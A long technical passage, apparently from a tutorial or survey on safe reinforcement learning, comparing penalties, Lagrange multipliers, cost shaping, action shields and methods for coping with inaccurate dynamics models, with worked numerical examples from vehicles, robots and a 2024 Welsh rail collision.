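The designer could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward at each violation instead of setting a limit. Suppose a shortcut adds 10 to the agent's reward and carries a 2% risk of a crash. With a penalty p, the crash risk lowers the reward by 0.02p on average, so the agent takes the shortcut unless p exceeds 500. With a penalty of 400, it would take the shortcut every time, even though 400 looks severe next to a gain of 10.

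If the rule allows no violations at all, some finite penalty is always large enough, at least in systems without randomness where failure follows within a bounded time once the agent has left the safe set. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove this, and also that any larger penalty leads to the same optimal behaviour. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a formula for a sufficient penalty. In their version, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and pays C at every later step. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and failure comes at most H steps after it has become unavoidable, it is enough that

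C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The vehicle from the braking example has a top speed of 20 metres per second, makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and receives rewards between 0 and 1. Once outside the safe set, it passes e within 67 steps, the time it needs to brake to a standstill. At γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.96. If the brakes were half as strong, H would double and C would have to exceed 2.8. With the original brakes and γ = 0.9, C would have to exceed about 1,160, because the lower discount factor gives very little weight to a crash 67 steps away. *ROSARL* (2023) likewise finds that the smallest sufficient penalty depends on the size and dynamics of the environment. A designer who sets a limit of zero can write the rule without knowing any of these numbers.

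When the rule allows some violations, a fixed penalty can fail whatever its size. Suppose a problem has one state and two actions. The risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the safe action has a reward and cost of 0. If the expected cost may be at most 0.5, the best policy picks the risky action half the time and gets an average reward of 0.5. With a penalty p, the risky action is worth 1 − p, so the agent always chooses it if p is below 1 and never does if p is above 1. At p = 1 both actions are worth 0, so every policy is optimal, and the penalty does not favor the right mixture over always taking the risky action.

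*ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one can compute the ideal penalty, fix it and then solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a CMDP may not, unless its limit is so extreme that either the reward or the cost dominates.

Designers may well dislike the mixture. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, notes that randomised decisions raise questions of accountability and are hard to reproduce and explain, for instance in autonomous driving. But the best policy without randomisation may be much worse, and even checking whether any such policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

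Fixed penalties are also laborious to tune when there are several rules. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, avoiding forbidden terrain 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each rule, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. Two of the 49 combinations for the first two rules gave a policy that met the requirements and did the task well, but none of the 343 combinations for all three rules did. A finer search might have found some, but each combination needs its own training run.

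A well-chosen penalty can nevertheless work as well as a constraint in practice. Mestres and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without lowering its body too far. An ordinary algorithm with the right penalty was about as safe and capable as their constrained method, but the right penalty size depended heavily on the task.

### The Lagrange multiplier

A Lagrange multiplier, usually written λ, is a penalty that the training program adjusts, like the collision fine in OpenAI's self-driving example. The program combines the return J(π), the expected cost C(π) and the limit d in one expression:

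L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The agent changes its policy to raise L. From time to time, the program measures the cost and updates the multiplier with a step size η:

λ ← max{0, λ + η(C(π) − d)}

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) updates the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so that the agent has time to respond to each penalty before the penalty changes.

In the one-state problem, suppose λ starts at 0.9 and η is 0.4. The agent takes the risky action every time, because it is worth 0.1 after the penalty. Its cost is 1, which is 0.5 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.2 to 1.1. Now the safe action is better and the cost drops to 0, which is 0.5 under the limit, so λ returns to 0.9 and the cycle repeats. Over time, the agent takes the risky action half the time, as it should. But at every moment its policy either breaks the limit or earns no reward, and if training stops,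 the agent keeps whichever policy it has.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this problem is general. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. No fixed combination of rewards singles out the right policy, and the multiplier method does not converge to it either. They solve this by continuing to update the multipliers after training and giving them to the policy as part of the state. Each multiplier then records how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement, so the policy can respond by catching up. Under stated conditions, the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability 1.

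That guarantee suits a patrol robot, which can spend extra time later in a region it has neglected. It is much weaker for collisions, since later caution does not undo them. Policies that output probabilities can also settle on a mixture instead of switching, but *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) warns that multipliers often overshoot and oscillate, a problem discussed in the next section.

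### Choosing the constraint and the limit

The wording of the original rule usually suggests a constraint. The designer needs to ask whether the harm comes from the first violation or accumulates over several, and whether the rule applies to each run or to an average over many runs.

| Original rule | Constraint | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The train must never pass e | Certain cost at each step | 0 |
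| At most one run in a thousand may pass e | Probability of any violation | 0.001 |
| The robot may spend 1% of its time in the corridor, on average | Expected visits, undiscounted | 1% of the number of steps |
| No shift may expose the robot to more than 5 units of radiation | Certain total cost, undiscounted | 5 |
| The car must obey the posted speed limits | Certain cost at each step, varying limit | The posted limit at each point |

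Where the table specifies a probability constraint, the designer can count only the first violation in each episode or accept the stricter limit on expected visits. A more direct option is to signal only at the end of each episode whether a violation occurred, but Mestres and colleagues found that this tended to stall learning.

A designer can require a limit to hold with certainty only if the dynamics allow it. If the brakes are unreliable, as in the earlier example, the designer has to choose an acceptable probability of breaking the limit or forbid movement. Wachi and colleagues add that limits that must hold with certainty generally give more safety but less reward.

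It helps to express the limit in units that people can judge. Roy and colleagues recommend a cost of 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not, so that the limit is the share of the time in which the behaviour may occur. With arbitrary costs, designers often do not know what limit is reasonable. Roy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers trained an agent without constraints, measured the costs it incurred, and set the limits accordingly. Limits set this way will affect the agent's behaviour, but they are not based on how much harm is acceptable.

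When the rule leaves the limit open, the designer can compare how much return the agent achieves under different limits. Moghimi and Ávila Pires train one policy that takes the limit, or budget, as an input, and then plot the return against the budget. If the curve flattens beyond a certain budget, a looser limit would permit more violations for almost no gain in return. The plot shows only this tradeoff, so someone still has to decide how much return to give up for safety.

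The limit should also be testable. To show with 95% confidence that a policy breaks a rule in fewer than one run in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a violation.

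## How training responds to the cost signal

A designer who wants no violations can set the limit on expected cost to zero. If costs are never negative, their average can be zero only when practically every run is free of violations, so this limit is as strict as a ban, but training often fails to meet it. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) trained simulated robots in Safety Gym to reach a goal or push a box without entering hazard zones or hitting pillars. Two standard algorithms were trained with a limit of zero, and neither reached zero violations even after training had levelled off. With a limit of 0.5, the average cost fell to about 0.5.

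One of the algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian, adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO. The other, constrained policy optimization (CPO), searches at each update for the policy with the highest estimated return among those close to the current policy and within the cost limit. If the current policy is over the limit, CPO ignores the reward and reduces the cost.

### Costs that are almost always zero

In these experiments, the robot incurs a cost of 1 for touching a pillar and a cost that grows the further it moves into a hazard zone. This kind of cost is called sparse because it is zero everywhere else, whether the robot is one centimetre from a hazard or across the room.

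A sparse cost, like the automaton penalties described earlier, arrives only after a violation. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) that an agent without prior knowledge must break the rule many times before the bad outcome affects its estimates for earlier states.

The cost signal also becomes rarer as the agent improves. He et al. update the policy every 30,000 steps, which is 30 runs if each lasts 1,000 steps. If one run in a hundred contains a violation, 74% of these batches contain none, and this rises to 97% if the rate falls to one run in a thousand. The agent then has almost no data from which to learn to avoid the remaining violations.

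To test whether a stricter limit would help, He and colleagues tried negative limits, which no policy can meet. CPO came close to zero violations with a limit of −0.1 and reached zero with −1, but its reward dropped sharply. This makes sense because CPO is then always over the limit and never optimises the reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved as it had with a limit of zero. It maximises J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where the limit d is a constant and does not affect which actions look costly. A lower limit can make λ grow faster, but λ only multiplies the same sparse cost.

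### Charging for every step towards an obstacle

A dense cost gives the agent information before a violation happens. He and colleagues charged the robot for any reduction in its distance D to the nearest obstacle:

cost = max{D(previous state) − D(current state), 0}

A robot that moves from 2 to 1.9 metres away receives a cost of 0.1, and one that moves farther away receives none. PPO-Lagrangian finished with almost no violations and a satisfactory reward. CPO reached zero violations quickly, but its reward was poor.

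The likely reason is that a robot can rarely cross a room full of hazards without approaching one of them. No useful policy then has a total cost of zero, so CPO again exceeds the limit and works only on reducing the cost. PPO-Lagrangian keeps weighing the cost against the reward, so it can accept a small cost for a useful step. The same cost function can therefore work well with one algorithm and fail with another.

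Small changes to the formula also matter. Without the maximum, the cost is negative whenever the robot moves away, and both algorithms failed to eliminate violations. The undiscounted sum of this cost over a run is the first distance minus the last, so a robot that starts 2 metres from the nearest obstacle, drives through a hazard and finishes 3 metres from the nearest one has a total of −1, which is within a limit of zero. In another version, the cost was 1 for every step that did not increase the robot's distance, including steps where it stood still. This nearly eliminated violations, but also most of the reward.

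### Searching for a cost function

After these failures, He and colleagues had a program search for a cost to add to the original one. The added cost comes from a small neural network that reads eight distance-sensor values and passes them through four hidden units to one output, which gives 41 adjustable parameters. The search runs as follows:

1. Create 50 networks with random parameters.
2. Train one CPO agent and one PPO-Lagrangian agent with each network's cost added to the original cost.
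3. Rank the networks by the original cost that the two trained agents still incur, and keep the best 10%. If more than 10% of the networks lead to zero violations, rank those by reward.
4. Make a new generation by adding random noise to the parameters of the survivors or rescaling them, and return to step 2.

No network in the first generation led to zero violations, but more and more did in later generations. With the best network, both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO reached zero violations in the environment used for the search and in three others with different tasks or obstacles. Both earned less reward than before. The cost also worked for a simulated car. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations while learning the task, because CPO never learned to do anything useful.

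A plot of the winning cost shows that it penalizes the area around each hazard, much like a safety margin. Training with a hand-made cost that had a wide margin also removed all violations, but the agents earned far less reward. The combined cost never fell to its limit of zero, even after the robots stopped breaking the rule. In that respect, the method resembles setting a negative limit, which also cannot be met. But the added cost varies by location, so the agent can lower it by staying away from hazards.

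Each generation of the search requires training 100 agents, most of which break the rule along the way, so the search is only suitable for a simulator. It took 54 hours on a computer with two graphics cards, compared with about four hours for an ordinary training run. Tairan He and colleagues warn that the cost signal they found is specific to Safety Gym's sensors and the two algorithms, and that a designer with a different system would have to search again.

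### Overshoot and underestimated costs

The multiplier's swings, described in the previous section, can cause violations. They arise because the ordinary multiplier tracks the accumulated excess over the limit, so it is still high when the cost reaches the limit. PID Lagrangian, a variant that borrows from control engineering, also responds to the present excess and to any recent rise in cost. Suppose the limit is 25 and three successive cost measurements are 35, 30 and 25. With a weight of 0.1 on the accumulated excess, the ordinary multiplier is 1, 1.5 and 1.5. Adding a weight of 0.1 on the present excess makes it 2, 2 and 1.5, so the penalty starts higher and is already falling when the cost reaches the limit.

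*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different problem that affects even this variant. Constrained algorithms usually rely on a cost critic, a neural network that estimates how much cost will follow from a state or action. Its estimates contain errors, and an agent that looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost will tend to pick one whose cost the critic has underestimated.

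For example, suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. With five such actions, the lowest estimate averages about 8.1. The critic then uses these low figures to estimate the costs of earlier states, so the error spreads. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the opposite bias, because an agent that looks for the highest reward tends to pick overestimated actions.

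Gao and colleagues measured the bias by comparing the critics' estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 actual runs of the same policy. The estimates for both CPO and PID Lagrangian were consistently much too low in several environments.

Their remedy, called MICE, stores unsafe states that the agent has recently visited and adds a cost to states that resemble them. Each of the ten most similar stored states contributes

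0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)

and the added cost is the square root of the sum, which the program then rescales. An identical state contributes 1, while one at a distance of 0.1 contributes only 0.09. The program gives the added cost more weight when the critic's estimates are below the measured costs and less when they are above. This weight also fades over the course of training, which Gao and colleagues use to prove that the critic converges to the correct values under standard assumptions.

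In eight tasks, MICE reduced violations while earning about as much reward as the methods it was compared with, and its critic's bias moved close to zero. Replacing the added cost with a constant gave worse results, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, which supports the idea that extra cost helps only in the right places. A simpler remedy, taking the higher of two critics' estimates, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

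The main experiments, however, used a limit of 25 rather than zero. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Safety Gymnasium, the current version of these environments, is designed around budgets for expected total cost. If an unsafe step has a cost of 1 and a run lasts 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 allows the agent to be unsafe 2.5% of the time. Gao and colleagues tested a limit of zero in only one task, where MICE complied with it. MICE also needs examples of violations for its memory, although they suggest filling the memory from existing data when violations are unacceptable.

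Recent results suggest that zero cost is still hard to reach. *RECREG* (2026), which proposes a shield that lets a learned safe policy take over, compares four methods on a Safety Gym task in which a robot drives to goals among hazards. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Method | Return | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no constraint | 22.2 | 5.6% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 19.1 | 1.1% |
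| RECREG's shield | 17.3 | 0.50% |
| AMBS, another shield | 16.7 | 0.38% |

The differences between the two shields are smaller than the variation between runs. The augmented Lagrangian method also adjusts a penalty during training, and *RECREG* attributes the method's remaining violations to fluctuations in that penalty. AutoCost is not among the four methods, so the table does not show whether it would still achieve zero violations here.

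### Correcting the action instead

A designer can block unsafe actions instead of training the agent to avoid them. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) divides the methods that guarantee this into three groups. The shields in earlier sections belong to the first two.

- **Masking** removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. If a policy accelerates with probability 0.5, holds its speed with probability 0.3 and brakes with probability 0.2, and accelerating is unsafe, the other two probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4.
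- **Replacement** lets the agent choose, then swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, either at random or from a fallback controller.
- **Projection** swaps an unsafe action for the nearest safe one.

For the braking vehicle at 100 metres and 20 metres per second, the barrier condition with κ = 0.5 allows accelerations up to −0.5 metres per second squared. If the agent proposes an acceleration of 1, projection changes it to −0.5. A fallback controller that always brakes fully gives −3, and a random replacement gives anything from −3 to −0.5.

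Masking is harder when the actions are continuous. Krasowski and colleagues shrink the agent's full range of actions to fit inside the safe range, but their method requires both ranges to have the same centre. The vehicle's full range runs from −3 to 3, so the method does not work when only braking is safe.

### The projection formula

Dalal and colleagues derived a simple formula for projection. Let c be a quantity that must stay at or below a limit C, such as a temperature. They assume that over one step it changes in proportion to the action a:

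c(next state) ≈ c(state) + g · a

Here g is a list of numbers, one for each component of the action, that shows how strongly each component raises c in the present state. The dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results. If the agent proposes the action μ, the nearest safe action is

a* = μ − λg, where λ = max{0, (c + g · μ − C) / (g · g)}

The numerator of λ is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit. Subtracting λg from the action lowers the predicted value by λ(g · g), so dividing by g · g gives the correction needed. This λ is also a Lagrange multiplier, but the program recomputes it at each step.

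Suppose c is 0.8, the limit is 0.9, g is (0.3, 0.4) and the agent proposes (1, 0.5). The predicted value is 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.3, which is 0.4 above the limit. Since g · g is 0.25, λ is 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6. The corrected action is (0.52, −0.14), which brings the predicted value down to 0.9.

With several limits, the program computes λ for each one and applies only the largest correction. This is correct if at most one limit requires a correction at a time, which is usually true for a robot near a single wall. For a robot in a corner, the designer can treat the distance to the nearer wall as one quantity.

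The formula looks only one step ahead, a serious weakness for anything with momentum. If c is the vehicle's position and decisions are 0.1 seconds apart, an acceleration a changes the next position by only 0.005a metres. At 20 metres per second and 1.9 metres from e, the vehicle would go 0.1 metres too far, so the formula requires braking at 20 metres per second squared, far more than the brakes can deliver. Dalal and colleagues account for momentum by tightening the limit a little, which is enough when a machine can stop or turn quickly. For the vehicle, it is better to constrain the braking margin from the earlier calculation.

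Dalal and colleagues train a small neural network to learn g from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, rather than writing it down by hand. They tested the method on a ball that had to stay inside a box and a spaceship that had to avoid walls, with two tasks for each and ten training runs per task. The corrected agents never broke a limit. Agents that received a penalty near the walls kept breaking limits, whatever the width of the penalised zone. In the spaceship tasks, only the corrected agents learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting walls, which ended their episodes early.

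The count of zero violations excludes the random data collection, when a run ended if it crossed a limit. On a real machine, Dalal and colleagues would set that limit conservatively and have a backup controller take over when it was crossed. Their comparison with penalties is also incomplete, since they varied the width of the penalised zone but not the size of the penalty.

### Whether to tell the agent

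Krasowski and colleagues compared all three kinds of correction on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms, trained each configuration ten times, and gave every correction method the same safe set. No corrected agent broke the rule during or after training. Without correction, three of the five algorithms produced quadrotor agents with violation rates of 94% to 96%, while a version of PPO that chooses from a short list of actions had no violations after training.

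Random replacement earned the most reward on average, although masking was slightly better with one algorithm. Projection did worse, partly because it leaves the system at the edge of what is safe, where the next set of safe actions is often smaller. With the SAC algorithm, the program had to correct about half of the actions under projection but only 5% under random replacement. Small numerical errors can also leave projection without a solution, so it needs a fallback.

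After a correction, the training program can record the action that the agent proposed and the reward that followed, which gives the agent no information about the change. It can instead record the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from the reward, or record the action that was carried out. The table gives the average reward for the quadrotor with random replacement, where values closer to zero are better. The share of actions that still needed correction after training is in brackets.

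| Algorithm | Proposed action | Proposed action with penalty | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) |
| PPO, list of actions | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.07 (1%) |

Recording the executed action badly harms PPO, even though it seems the most faithful choice, because PPO assumes that its data come from its own current policy. It makes little difference to the other three algorithms, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. The penalty helps PPO here and does little for the rest. Averaged over all five algorithms, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections for both replacement and projection. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend it as the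 first choice, but warn that other tasks may need a more carefully chosen penalty.

### What each method needs to know

The methods in this section differ greatly in how much they require the designer to know about the dynamics.

| Method | Knowledge of the dynamics | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| CPO or PPO-Lagrangian with a sparse cost | None | A way to detect violations |
| Cost for approaching an obstacle | None | Distances to obstacles |
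| AutoCost | None in the form of equations | A simulator in which many agents can fail |
| MICE | None | A record of unsafe states |
| Dalal and colleagues' projection | The effect of an action on the constrained quantity over one step, learned from data | Enough room to stop or turn |
| Replacement with a guarantee | A model that can verify the proposed action | One safe action in every state |
| Projection with a guarantee | The same, in a form that allows a search for the nearest safe action | A fallback if the search fails |
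| Masking with a guarantee | A model that can identify most or all of the safe actions in each state | A fast way to compute them |

For the last three methods, the model can be much simpler than the real system, but it must allow for every movement the system can make, including those caused by disturbances. Krasowski and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has few variables and a bounded disturbance to cover everything it leaves out. A larger bound makes the model easier to justify but shrinks the set of actions the agent may take.

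## When the description of the dynamics is wrong

A designer who calculates a safe set from false equations gets the wrong set. Suppose the vehicle's brakes deliver 3 metres per second squared in the model but only 2 in reality. At 20 metres per second, the braking rule lets the vehicle come within 66.7 metres of e before it has to brake fully, while the real stopping distance is 100 metres. An agent that obeys the rule and brakes as hard as it can from the 66.7-metre mark will pass e at 11.5 metres per second. A monitor that only checks the agent's decisions against the rule would raise no alarm.

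The rule is correct here, because the vehicle should not pass e. The error is in one number that describes the brakes, so rewording the rule would not help.

A similar error may have contributed to a railway accident that involved no learning agent. On 21 October 2024, a passenger train failed to stop in a passing loop near Talerddig in Wales. It ran about 1,080 metres past its stopping point and hit an oncoming train, killing a passenger. The grip between wheels and rails was low, though not exceptionally so for October, and neither of the train's two sanding systems released any sand onto the rails. According to *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, a possible underlying factor was that the safety model for the signalling assumed a predictable braking rate regardless of grip. The signalling system's design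 also permitted smaller safety margins, which made the railway more dependent on sanding systems. The investigation found no evidence that any of the companies involved had recognised this.

A wrong model can also make an agent too cautious. If the vehicle can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop, but the rule still requires 66.7. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) reports that a shield based on an inaccurate model can intervene needlessly or miss imminent failures, depending on the direction of the error.

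The effect of a modeling error also depends on the system's safety margin. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested controllers on machines whose mass differed from the model's by 30%. A pendulum with a margin of 1.9 degrees triggered a safety override on 30% of steps when it was lighter than modeled and on 5% when it was heavier. A quadrotor with a margin of 9 degrees triggered the override on at most 0.2% of steps in either case.

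### Planning for the worst case

The designer can replace the single braking figure with a range and build the safe set for the lowest value in it. If the brakes deliver at least 2 metres per second squared, the rule requires 100 metres of stopping distance, and the agent is safe with any brakes in the range. If the brakes deliver 3, the vehicle starts braking 33 metres earlier than necessary.

The required stopping distance rises quickly as the guaranteed braking falls. A bound of 1 metre per second squared requires 200 metres and a bound of 0.5 requires 400. With a bound of zero, no distance is enough. Beyond the loop at Talerddig, on a steep downhill stretch with exceptionally low grip, the train did not slow down at all although its brakes were on. No useful bound on braking would have covered that stretch. Protection there had to come from other measures, such as working sanders or an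 engineered barrier between an overrunning train and the single line, which the site lacked.

The same approach works for constrained Markov decision processes. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) warns that a policy trained in a simulator may easily violate its constraints in the real environment. Its training method therefore requires the policy to meet the cost limit under every transition model in a set of possible models.

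Training becomes harder because the worst model for the reward may not be the worst model for the cost. For example, a weak engine delays the vehicle most, but weak brakes put it in the most danger. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, point out that the usual methods based on Lagrange multipliers lose their theoretical justification in this setting. Their algorithm reduces the worst-case cost while the policy exceeds the cost limit and otherwise raises the worst-case reward. They prove that it finds a policy that meets the limit and comes within ε of the best return, in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε².

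### Detecting a mismatch while the agent runs

Another option is to trust the model until the measurements contradict it. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, use two of the monitors described earlier. As long as the model monitor finds that the last movement fits the equations, the agent may choose only actions that the controller monitor permits. Otherwise, the restriction is no longer proven to keep the agent safe, and the agent may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the agent visits during and after training is safe, as long as the model describes the environment accurately.

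They tested this with a simulated cruise control that has to follow another car without hitting it or losing it. The agent could brake, accelerate or hold its speed relative to the car in front, and it learned by tabular Q-learning. In a second experiment, the simulator had a 5% chance of moving the cars 2 units closer together, a possibility the model did not allow for. The table shows what the policies did from 12,848 starting states after 100,000 training steps.

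| Environment | Method | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 5% disturbances | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| 5% disturbances | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors almost eliminated crashes, even with disturbances that the theorem does not cover. But the protected agent lost the other car from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that their method led to significantly fewer such cases than ordinary Q-learning, but by their own figures it led to more than five times as many. Steady following became more common but remained rare.

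A third experiment gave the agent a goal for the periods when the model fails. The program measured how far the current state was from any state consistent with the model, and rewarded the agent for reducing that distance. With disturbances on half of the steps, the number of starting states that led to a crash fell from 41 to 34. With disturbances on 5% of the steps, it fell from 3 to 2. These differences are too small to show much.

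A monitor can also detect the mismatch too late. While the vehicle with weak brakes is accelerating or cruising, its motion matches the model. If it first brakes at 66.7 metres, the monitor measures a speed of 19.8 metres per second after 0.1 seconds, where the model predicts 19.7. By then 64.7 metres remain, and the vehicle needs 98 to stop. A brief brake test at a greater distance would have revealed the problem in time.

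### Narrowing the unknowns during the run

An agent with fixed worst-case bounds stays cautious even after it has had time to measure the system. The train shield of Feng and colleagues, described earlier, avoids this by tightening its bounds on the brakes during the run.

Because measurements are noisy, each bound needs a margin. Suppose a steady push from behind reduces the train's braking by an unknown constant amount, and each reading of that amount has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared. For the probability that the bound is wrong to be at most one in ten million, the bound must be 5.2 standard deviations, or 2.6 metres per second squared, above a single reading. Averaging n independent readings divides this margin by √n. The table assumes a full braking command of 3 and an average reading of 0.2.

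| Number of readings | Margin (m/s²) | Guaranteed braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance at 20 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 0.52 | 2.28 | 88 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 2.54 | 79 |

Each statistical estimate uses up part of a safety budget, which is the total probability of failure that the designer accepts. Once the budget is used up, the bounds no longer change and the shield keeps using them. A separate policy, which the agent can learn, decides when to use the budget and which readings to average. It must do so without seeing the readings' values, because otherwise it could select the ones that make the brakes look strong.

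Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run is safe with probability at least one minus the budget, assuming that the equations have the right form and that the noise follows the stated distribution. They compared three kinds of agent in several tasks, with three training runs each. The fixed-bounds agents had the same shield but could not tighten its bounds.

| Task | Return without a shield | Return with fixed bounds | Return with tightening bounds | Training crashes without a shield |
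|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, accurate sensors | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

No shielded agent crashed. On the hilly track, tightening the bounds recovered about half of the return lost with fixed bounds, and in the other tasks it recovered most or all of the loss. The robot, which could not learn its task with fixed bounds, learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and move along the bank until it found the bridge.

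The method requires an expert to write the model and complete the proofs. Of the 32 statements to be proved across the tasks, 27 needed little or no human help. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user of the theorem prover could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

### Learning a model and bounding its errors

A designer might not have equations with only a few unknowns. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a neural network to predict the system's next state and then measure how wrong its predictions are.

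They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the form of the dynamics or the network. The program compares predictions with what happened in a set of calibration runs and sorts the errors by size. With 1,000 runs and a tolerance of 10%, the error bound is the 901st smallest error. In a new run under the same conditions, the error has at least a 90% chance of staying within this bound. The bound has to cover every step of a run, so the program either divides the 10% among the steps or bounds a weighted maximum of the errors across steps.

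To check a policy, the program predicts the path the policy will produce from a starting state and surrounds each predicted state with a region the size of the error bound. The path passes if no region touches the unsafe set. For example, if the network predicts that the vehicle will stop 5 metres short of e, the path passes with an error bound of 3 metres but fails with an error bound of 6 metres.

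Ma and colleagues then give a lower limit on the probability that a run of a given length is safe:

(share of starts that pass − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

The experiments checked N = 2,000 starting states, with a tolerance of α = 0.1 for prediction errors and δ = 0.05 for an unrepresentative sample of starts. With these values, the formula guarantees a safety probability of only 83%, even if every start passes. A designer who wanted 99.9% would have to check more than five million starts, and all would have to pass.

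The theorem also assumes that the error bound is equally reliable from every starting state, while conformal prediction normally guarantees reliability only on average. This hardly affects the result when nearly all starting states pass.

The experiments covered seven settings with carts, cars, drones and other simulated robots. In pole-balancing, none of the five comparison methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while the new method's guarantee extended to at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. For the drones, two comparison methods matched the new method's guarantees in some tasks, but only because the drones had learned to stay in place.

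### Repairing a shield whose assumptions fail

A shield for a discrete system guarantees nothing once the environment does something that the description rules out. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) corrects the description while the system is running and computes a new shield. GR(1) is a restricted form of linear temporal logic in which assumptions about the environment imply guarantees about the controller. The restriction makes computing a controller much faster.

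One of their examples is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water has risen too high, and must be off after methane has appeared, because it could cause an explosion. The description assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules. The repair has three steps:

1. Weaken the assumption until it allows what has just happened.
2. Check whether any controller can still satisfy all the rules.
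3. If none can, weaken the rules until one can, and compute a new shield.

In the mine, the program removes the assumption and changes the first rule so that the pump is required to run only when the water is high and there is no methane. Weakening the methane rule would also have resolved the conflict. Georgescu and colleagues weakened the water rule on the grounds that pumping in methane is highly dangerous. That is a judgement about harm and does not follow from the logic. In this case, correcting the description also meant changing the rule, so the designer should decide beforehand which rules may be weakened.

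They trained agents in a mine where the assumption held and tested them in one where it could fail. Agents with the repaired shield always satisfied the weakened rules and had an average reward of −765. A fixed controller computed from the weakened rules also always satisfied them, but its average reward was −1,018. Agents with fixed shields never succeeded, and CPO and PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in 1% of tests. Success here means satisfying the weakened rules, because no controller could have satisfied the original ones when both hazards occurred together.

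In the video game *Seaquest*, the shield assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the tests it used two once the supply fell to 48. The repair dropped the goal of reaching divers at certain depths and kept the rule against running out of oxygen. The submarine never ran out with the repaired shield, and almost always did with the original. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also avoided running out, but earned rewards of about 20, compared with 59 for the repaired shield.

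The change came early enough for the submarine to survive it. At 4 units of depth per step, surfacing from the maximum depth of 92 takes 23 steps, which use 46 units of oxygen at the faster rate of consumption. If the change had come with 30 units of oxygen left, the old shield could already have let the submarine go too deep for any repair to save it.

### When conditions change after the measurements

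Suppose the vehicle gathers its data on a dry track, where the brakes slow it at 3 metres per second squared, and rain then reduces this to 2. A worst-case rule built for 2 remains valid because it does not depend on the dry-track data. Fulton and Platzer's theorem no longer applies, although their monitor can still detect the change once the vehicle brakes.

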